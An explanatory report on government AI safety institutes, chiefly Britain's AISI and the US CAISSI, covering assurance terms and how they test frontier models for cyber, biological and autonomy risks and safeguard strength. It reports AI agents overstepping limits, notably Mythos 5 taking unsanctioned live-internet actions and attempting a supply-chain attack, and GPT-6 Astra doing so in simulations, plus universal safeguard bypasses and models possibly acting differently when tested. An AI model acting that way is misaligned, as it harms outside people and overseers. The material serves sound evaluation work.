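# Government-backed AI evaluation and safety institutes as a model for public AI assurance

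## What is public AI assurance, and which bodies carry it out?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, checking and communicating whether an AI system meets stated requirements, so that someone other than its maker can rely on the result. Private firms, charities and universities do some of this work. Public AI assurance is the part that governments fund, and it has had dedicated institutions since 2023. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries run safety institutes, which are state-funded bodies whose technical staff evaluate advanced AI. Their official names may refer to safety, security or standards. Research councils, which are public agencies that award research grants and do little or no testing themselves, fund longer-term research that supports the tests.

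Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) have the fullest public records of the institutes. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Both institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Assurance and the words around it

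Much of the vocabulary comes from accounting and product safety, and writers on AI use it in different ways. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried out an assurance method on a tool that a government agency uses to allocate housing assistance. To help keep the terms apart, suppose a similar tool reads applications and ranks households by need, and its vendor built it on a frontier model rented from a large developer.

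An evaluation is a structured test that yields evidence about what a system can do, tends to do, or does to its users. For example, an evaluator could give the housing tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's surname and count how often the ranking changes. The agency cannot decide whether to buy the tool from that count alone. Assurance includes the test as well as setting a requirement in advance (such as a change in fewer than one pair in a hundred), checking that the evaluator tested the version the agency will receive, and explaining the result to people who did not run the test.

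"Audit" is the most contested term. Kim and colleagues borrow a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements against its records and an assurance engagement also examines how the firm produces those records. For them, an audit of the housing tool would examine its outcomes after deployment, mainly to find fault. Assurance would include the audit but continue throughout the tool's life, also cover the agency's and vendor's working practices, and aim at improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit much more broadly, as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Such an audit provides assurance, and provides more of it the less the auditor has taken on trust. The paper distinguishes this from verification, which confirms whether one specific claim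 is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training.

The disagreement is largely about labels, since both groups want an outsider to examine processes as well as outputs. But it has a practical consequence for safety institutes, which mostly publish evaluations. Testing a model through its ordinary interface, however skilfully, is an evaluation by anyone's definition, but it is not an audit in Brundage and colleagues' sense because the tester never examines the company.

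Certification is a certifier's formal statement that a product meets a published standard, and the product either passes or fails. Accreditation is an authorised body's formal recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, whose certification manufacturers choose to pay for when buyers avoid products that no trusted outsider has checked. Regulation is a set of binding rules backed by penalties, and a regulator may require a certificate or an audit, or neither. In Britain, equality and data-protection law would already apply to the housing tool, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a patchy legal framework in which many regulators deal with some AI harms and no single body co-ordinates those regulators.

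The example also shows why state testers start with the underlying model. The housing agency can test its own tool, but it cannot find out how the developer trained the model or how well the model's safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. However, a good result for the model does not show whether this particular tool treats applicants fairly.

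### The case for public provision

Developers know far more about their models than the people who buy, insure or regulate them. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, and developers that grant more can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. If a buyer, such as a housing agency, cannot tell a carefully tested model from a carelessly tested one, it has no reason to pay extra for care, and a developer that spent money on safety may lose the sale to one that spent less and made the same claims.

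Developers could close some of the gap by publishing their own test results, and many do, but a company that grades its own model also wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification. This supports outside testing, but a private auditor could do it if it stayed independent of its clients. Accounting gives some reason to doubt that it would. Brundage and colleagues use the Enron and Wirecard scandals to illustrate what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and auditors of frontier AI would also have only a few large companies to work for. A publicly funded tester does not need developers' fees, though it still needs their cooperation to get access to a model before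 release.

Test results are also a public good in the economist's sense. Once someone publishes a finding about a model, every housing agency that uses the model can benefit without using the finding up, and nobody can easily charge them for it. Each buyer therefore has reason to wait for another to pay, so the market supplies too few tests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car testing, in which the US road-safety agency runs vehicles with crash-test dummies into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. But this argument depends on the results being published. According to the same report, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the American institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Guidance on method is still appearing, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI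 draft about measuring uplift, the difference that AI help makes to how well people do a task.

Some testing also depends on secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen or a piece of malware would help an attacker, a tester has to know where attackers usually get stuck, and defence and intelligence agencies hold much of that information. Developers also withhold details of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat models for fear of helping attackers. A government body can work with both the agencies and the developers. CAISSI's own evaluations are unclassified, but according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, its remit includes developing evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief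 AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as its interim director. A university or an audit firm would find such links hard to copy, and this is probably the argument for public testing that opponents find hardest to answer.

### The case against

Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release, but they argue against relying mainly on governments. Frontier systems change quickly and require deep expertise, and most governments struggle to recruit enough specialists, keep them, and adapt when a new kind of model arrives. Government audits could also concentrate power. A government already makes the rules, enforces them and runs national security policy, so if it also performs the audits, fewer institutions are left that might catch its mistakes.

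The staffing problem is partly financial. ABC News puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. AISI has tried to get round the problem by hiring from the leading laboratories and by organising itself, in its own description, like a startup inside government. That seems to have worked so far, but the cost is ongoing. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names access to talent and voluntary cooperation as the two things that have made AISI's work possible, and calls for both to be protected.

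Testing also carries risks. AISI was among the organisations that reported incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, left to carry out a task, acted beyond what their operators intended. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that AISI had deliberately given its test environment internet access, had stopped all relevant activity once it detected the incident, and was now tightening its controls. A public body that tests for dangerous capabilities has to contain them as well as any company does, so it needs more resources to do the job properly.

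The objection with the most recent evidence is that these institutes are vulnerable to political direction. ABC News reports that the US administration hired and fired a director of the American institute within days in April 2026, that the successor resigned after a few months, and that institute officials have since begun reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials were to move to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others expect the institute to gain standing, and perhaps funding, from being closer to the president.

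Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine AI companies while the state sets minimum requirements for the auditors' independence and competence, accredits or supervises them, and penalises negligent work. Financial auditing already works in a similar way. The proposal does little to solve the problem of classified knowledge, and it assumes legal powers over auditors and developers that today's safety institutes do not have.

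### From Bletchley to the present names

In November 2023 the British government announced the AI Safety Institute at the first international AI safety summit, which it held at Bletchley Park. The institute took over from a task force that ministers had set up earlier that year. Narayan calls the institute the first body of its kind in the world. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week and placed it within NIST. Japan followed in February 2024.

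*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a policy brief by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, found that these three institutes had much in common despite their different settings. All were technical government bodies with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, supported by research, standards and cooperation with others. The brief also reported analysts' complaints that the institutes specialised too narrowly and might duplicate the work of existing agencies.

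Two years on, the description still fits the British and American bodies quite well, though both have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the center would stay within the agency and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. By October 2026 the center had become CAISSI, a name that reflects President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Japan's and Canada's institutes kept "safety" in their names. The Canadian institute is also abbreviated CAISI, like the American one before its latest renaming, and this often causes confusion.

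### The main bodies

| Body | Host | Founded | Staff and budget | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | 2023 | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | None |
| CAISSI (United States) | NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 | $10 million a year; acting director | None |
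| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 | — | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | C$50 million over five years, pledged in 2024 | None |
| European AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | — | Can demand information, evaluate general-purpose models and fine providers under the EU's AI Act |

The AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year, which roughly agrees with the one-eighth comparison. That figure excludes its priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the extra £120 million but gives no period for it, so nobody can yet convert it into an annual budget. It is also unclear which department hosts the institute. In October 2026 its website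 still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Narayan's statement on its work the month before came from the Cabinet Office, and the Commons committee that has examined it now scrutinises a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The last column matters more than the budgets. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. AISI is not a regulator either, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before its release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and the company disagree about safety. Unlike the other bodies in the table, the European AI Office is a regulator with technical staff, so it does not fit the first-wave pattern.

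A more basic gap, the first of ten the committee lists in British AI policy, is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Assurance means checking a system against stated requirements, so if the government has stated none, AISI can report what a frontier model can do but not whether it passes. The committee holds that ministers answerable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. That seems right, and it means that better testing will not fill this gap.

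### Research councils and their calendar

Britain's research councils are part of an agency called UK Research and Innovation. The closest American equivalent is the National Science Foundation. Such agencies publish a call for proposals, send the proposals to academic reviewers, and fund the winners, commonly for three to five years. That suits universities, where a doctoral student hired on a grant needs about that long to finish. Months can pass between the call and the first day of research.

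Model developers work on shorter timescales than research funders. Narayan told Parliament that, in AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above that trend. If that rate held over a three-year grant, task length would increase roughly 150-fold. A proposal to evaluate one particular model could therefore be out of date before its review was complete.

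Grants make more sense for questions that will still matter after a model is replaced. One example is whether a test on invented applications predicts how the housing tool will treat real households. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its designers claim it measures. Answering it might take years of fieldwork, and the answer would also apply to the next model. A team working to a release date can rarely attempt such a study. Peer review is slow, but it weeds out weak designs and keeps ministers at some distance from the choice of individual projects. The two kinds of body overlap a little, since AISI also has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

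## How do state evaluators measure dangerous capabilities and safeguards?

Safety institutes test what a frontier model could help someone do, what it could do by itself, and how well its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, stop it from giving harmful help. Most of the published figures come from AISI, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The report is still a good baseline, although AISI's 2026 work has superseded much of what it reported on cyberattacks.

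### One evaluation from start to finish

One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a network of computers that evaluators build for a model to attack. Like other tests of dangerous capabilities, it starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how they would do it and where AI might help. Here the attacker already has a foothold in a small company's network and wants to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI tests whether an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, could finish the attack without a human.

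The evaluators then choose tasks that fit the threat. AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a small system and retrieves a hidden string of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for the risks AISI had in mind, so AISI started building its own networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. Its attack chain has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones.

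Evaluators then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. For The Last Ones, they connect the model to a simple agent program and a standard kit of security tools, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its 2026 incident report that it also had developers' cyber filters switched off as standard, to find the most a model could do. Elicitation can change the result considerably. In one experiment in the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's tools and instructions. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it needed about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate.

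A human baseline makes the score easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) reports that the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need for the whole range. This baseline is uncertain, because the 14 hours were estimated rather than timed, and by July 2026 AISI was estimating roughly 20 hours for the full attack.

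AISI tests each model repeatedly (ten times in its later comparisons), records how far it gets each time, and reports the average, best and worst results. Giving credit for partial progress lets AISI compare models that all fail to finish, but it doesn't show why they fail. A model that stalls at step 11 may lack the hacking skill for step 12 or may have lost track of its plan.

Finally, AISI has to interpret the results, and with no government risk thresholds to apply, it compares them with the developer's. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, wants safeguards at its "Critical" cyber threshold to stop attackers from using a model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. AISI can tell OpenAI whether the institute's tests support the rating. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of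 GCHQ that advises organisations on security, and the NCSC turns the findings into advice for businesses.

### Inspect, the software behind the tests

In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, its framework for writing and running evaluations, as open-source software. An Inspect evaluation has up to four main parts:

- The dataset is a list of test items. Each has an input, such as a question or a set of instructions, and usually a target, such as the right answer or a marking guide.
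- The solver is the procedure that gets an answer out of the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. A more elaborate one adds instructions, supplies tools and lets the model work for hundreds of turns, so most elicitation happens here.
- The scorer compares the model's output with the target. It may look for an exact string of text or ask a second model to grade a long answer.
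- The sandbox is an isolated computing environment. If the model writes a program or issues a command, it runs there and not on the evaluator's own machines.

The surname test on the housing tool could run in Inspect. The dataset would hold the pairs of applications, the solver would submit them to the tool, and the scorer would check whether the ranking changed. The tool only reads and ranks applications, so the evaluator might not need a sandbox.

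Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can change only the model to make a fair comparison, or only the solver to find out how much elicitation matters. Anyone can examine and use Inspect's code, and in November 2024 AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations. However, AISI does not publish the details of its high-risk tasks because they could help an attacker, so only people with access to those tasks can repeat the tests that matter most for national security.

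Sandboxes have become harder to design well as models have improved. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Cutting a sandbox off from the internet makes it safer but less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber tests for that reason.

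### Single cyber tasks and the length of task a model can finish

Ranges take months to build, so AISI does much of its cyber testing with a suite of 96 narrower tasks, each requiring the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) groups the 70 tasks AISI uses for comparisons over time by level of experience. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years', and 8 an expert with more than ten.

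According to the Trends Report, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. Progress since then has been much faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports on the six tasks in the suite that would take an expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit.

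Success rates are hard to compare across suites of different difficulty, so AISI also reports a time horizon, using a method from the research non-profit METR. The method assigns each task a length, the time a human expert would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. The Trends Report, which uses the easier 50% threshold, gives a figure of over an hour for the best models in mid-2025, up from less than ten minutes in early 2023.

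The trend over time attracts more attention than any single horizon. If a model can now finish tasks of length *H* and the doubling time is *d* months, then after *t* months the length is

*H* × 2^(*t*/*d*).

The Trends Report estimates the doubling time *d* at roughly eight months, which would raise a 30-minute limit to four hours in two years. In February 2026 AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At that rate, the limit would reach about 17 hours in the same two years. A revision of a few months in *d* therefore makes a large difference to anyone planning defences, because it raises the two-year limit from half a working day to about two days of skilled work.

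When AISI recalculated its 4.7-month doubling time leaving out one model at a time, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks. However, AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, so AISI could not use the suite to confirm a 17-hour horizon even if a model reached one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have already come close to that 12-hour limit, with results well above the trend. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep scores low enough to measure, so the published horizons understate what the models can do. The direction of the trend is well established, but AISI has too few long tasks to measure the current rate.

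### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine separate skills. When AISI wrote the Trends Report, the best models could often reach the first goal in one of its ranges but seldom the second or third. Folkerts and colleagues then tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. They also found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, without requiring any extra skill from the operator.

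Both ranges were fairly easy targets because their designers had planted weaknesses for an attacker to find and nobody was defending the networks. Real companies have security staff and alarms, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range's builders worked from a threat model and had the security design reviewed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that it follows many recommended defensive practices.

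| Reported | Range | Model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-4o (2024) | Average of 1.7 of 32 steps with 10 million tokens | Folkerts and colleagues |
| March 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 9.8 of 32 steps with 10 million tokens | Folkerts and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Cooling Tower | Most recent models tested | Averages of 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps | Folkerts and colleagues |
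| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 runs | AISI |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished in 6 of 10 runs | AISI |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished in 3 of 10 runs | AISI |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never finished | Constantin |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Finished in all 11 completed runs | Constantin |
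| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished in all 12 runs | Constantin |

The May results for Mythos Preview come from a newer version than the one AISI tested in April, and only the newer version finished Cooling Tower. A test result therefore applies to a particular version of a model, and a buyer who knows only the product's name may be relying on a test of a different version.

The Zero Energy range took five months to build. In November, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI tested the model on it in four days. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to Constantin, besides running known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

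Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so they can be ranked by time and cost but not by success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, both small sums for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

This result supports only limited conclusions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the public would not get the same performance. Constantin also reports a misconfiguration related to the tests, and one simulated network cannot represent every company's defences. Even so, an unplanted route is a much better test of an attacker than a planted one, and the government took the result seriously. AISI said its findings supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.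 On the same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which addresses all organisations, not only those that use AI.

### Chemistry and biology

The usual worry in chemistry and biology is that a model might make up for an attacker's lack of training. An attacker needs facts, a workable plan, and the ability to recover when an experiment goes wrong. AISI has tests for each, some closer to real laboratory work than others.

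AISI tests models' knowledge with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology. It gave the same questions to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. In 2022, models did clearly worse than these experts on the biology questions. Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher in relative terms. That is a score of about 61%, so the best model still got many of the questions wrong.

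Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to practice. AISI has models grade each protocol on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that an essential component is missing. It tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check whether the grades were reliable. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. The models were worse at designing plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble them in the right order.

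In troubleshooting tests, models answer the kinds of questions that come up when an experiment fails. Human experts scored 44% in biology, and AISI found that the most advanced models did almost 90% better, which implies a score of a little over 80%. Another version includes photographs of equipment or samples, because a novice may be unable to describe a problem in words. Models overtook experts on that version in mid-2025. The troubleshooting results probably matter more than those on factual knowledge, because books and the internet already supply facts, while patient expert help has always been hard to find.

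Unlike these tests, an uplift study involves the kind of person the threat model describes, because people attempt the task with and without AI. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a laboratory procedure on viruses. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 34% with AI, not 47%. The interval leaves little doubt that the models helped, but how much they helped is less certain.

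Someone who can write a protocol may be unable to carry it out. AISI reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is weak evidence by itself that the model helped, because more determined participants may also have asked more questions. A randomised comparison in a laboratory would give much stronger evidence, but it is slow and expensive, and AISI would have to decide how much of the result it could safely publish.

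AISI's chemistry and biology posts from October 2026 shift the focus from chatbots to specialised biological models. One study tested whether coding agents can rebuild a published biological AI tool from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original is less effective than its owners hope. The other study tested whether developers can make open protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to legitimate uses, but someone might be able to restore the capability with further training.

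### Autonomy

Autonomy evaluations address the risk that a model might act outside anyone's control, without a human attacker directing it, for instance by copying itself to computers that its developer does not run. AISI cannot test for this directly, so it tests for skills that a model would need first. It calls the more general skills precursors, and it also tests simplified versions of AI research and self-replication.

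Ordinary software work is one indicator. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%, and METR's doubling time of about four months suggests the figure is far higher now. To measure self-replication, AISI wrote a benchmark called RepliBench, whose tasks include passing an identity check at a financial service and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On the 11 tasks that AISI tracks over time, the success rate rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models in summer 2025. The models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified, and that in a real attempt a model would have to complete them in sequence without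 anyone noticing.

High scores on these tests don't show whether a model would do any of this unasked. A model may be able to pass an identity check but never try unless instructed. Evaluators therefore also run simulations that give the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to exceed its permissions. AISI had a pressing reason to run these simulations in 2026, because models had exceeded their permissions in its own tests.

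AISI's technical paper on that incident, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, covers 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July. In 19 instances an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, in some cases against real people and organisations. In the most serious one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. The model opened an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. It is unclear how far the model understood that the people were real.

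AISI then built a simulation in which a model could make the same kind of choice without reaching anyone outside it. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This result is in tension with OpenAI's description of Astra as better at respecting the boundaries of a task, which Gooding quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

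Both can be true, because a model may behave better in most situations and worse in one, and a developer's tests will not include every situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI compared models within one artificial scenario, so its finding does not estimate how often Astra would attempt such an attack in ordinary use. A model might also behave differently if it recognises a simulation, or might cheat at a test. Still, the simulations are hard to dismiss as far-fetched, because another company's model had already behaved this way once on the live internet.

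### Safeguards

The capability tests mostly measure a model with its safeguards removed. In safeguard tests, AISI's experts turn the safeguards back on and act as attackers seeking answers that the developer's policy forbids. They look for a universal bypass that works across many kinds of harmful request. The bypass must also leave the model's answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, since confused answers are of little use to an attacker.

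By December 2025 AISI had found such a bypass in every system it had tested. Buyers can't use a pass-or-fail test to choose between systems that all fail, so AISI measures how much effort a bypass takes. Underwriters Laboratories rates some safes similarly, by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to bypass the later system's. A novice would need far longer for the later system.

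The comparison is encouraging, but it involves only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Basic attacks succeeded against other recent systems, and even the well-defended ones were often weaker outside biology. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. That makes outside testing more useful, because a buyer cannot infer good safeguards from a model's general reputation.

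Expert hours are also becoming a less dependable measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that can produce universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. If attackers acquire similar automation, the seven hours that a system holds out against a person may overstate its protection. AISI has also extended its tests to the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their own models.

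### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Safeguards of this kind work best while the developer keeps control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so anyone can download it. Users can then cheaply train away its refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open weights have advantages for privacy, cost and research. For a dangerous capability, though, the key question is how soon after it appears in a closed model everyone will be able to get it from an open-weight one.

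AISI measures this delay by testing an open-weight model, finding the closed model that performed about as well, and counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on the narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so the gap was four months. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, trailed by five months on the narrow tasks. AISI therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It gives less weight to the ranges because it has only a few of them.

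A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but on tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The safeguards on DeepSeek's model were little obstacle, because it refused tasks only occasionally and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

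For defenders, the gap before open-weight models catch up is a period when the strongest tools are available mainly through companies that can monitor and block their users. AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so a gap of 4 to 7 months would put open-weight models of similar skill between August and November of that year. AISI warns against relying on such projections, because those two models made an unusually large jump and open developers might need longer to match it. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

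## How do state evaluators measure effects on people and society?

Capability tests such as AISI's cyber ranges measure what a model can do when an expert evaluator uses it. Ordinary users ask vaguer questions, believe some wrong answers, ignore some right ones, and use the model repeatedly. Even if the housing tool passes its surname test, one hurried caseworker might accept every ranking without reading the applications, while another might overrule the tool more often for some families than for others. Different households would get help depending on the caseworker, though the tool's test score would be the same.

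Socio-technical evaluation therefore examines a system together with its users and setting. In AI safety testing, the usual starting point is *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023). *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) summarises its scheme as three layers: what the model can do, what happens when people interact with it, and its effects on wider systems. The surname test of the housing tool belongs to the capability layer. An evaluator would have to watch caseworkers use the tool to learn about the interaction layer. A systemic effect might appear only if every agency in a region bought the same tool, because a household it ranked wrongly would then have nowhere else to apply.

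A good result in one layer doesn't guarantee a good result in the next. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) treats performance and risk as separate quantities, because a system can do its job very well and still contribute to harm. NIST's ARIA programme starts with risks that an observer can see in a conversation and leaves broader effects, such as those on the workforce, for later.

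### The ARIA pilot

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report on the programme's pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven text chatbots. NIST does not select the systems it tests, so the pilot tried out the method on volunteered systems, and its results do not represent the market. NIST ran the tests in three everyday scenarios, each used as a proxy for a more serious risk.

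| Scenario | What the user wants | Graver risk | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series up to a chosen episode | Easier access to private or dangerous information, such as details of biological materials | The chatbot reveals a later plot twist, or withholds an earlier one |
| Meal Planner | A recipe that fits a diet or allergy | Worse performance for some groups of people | The chatbot suggests nuts to someone with a nut allergy |
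| Pathfinder | A travel plan | Confident false statements | The chatbot gives a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu |

*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the stand-ins. A stand-in keeps the way people try to get information out of a chatbot but removes the hazardous content. NIST can then recruit members of the public, reuse the scenario, and plan to release the dialogues. It is less clear that the results carry over to the graver risk. AISI found that safeguards were uneven across subjects, so a chatbot that reveals the ending of *Friends* might still withhold information about pathogens quite well. The Meal Planner has a different problem, because its graver risk is a form of bias, and governments have since removed bias and misinformation from official remits.

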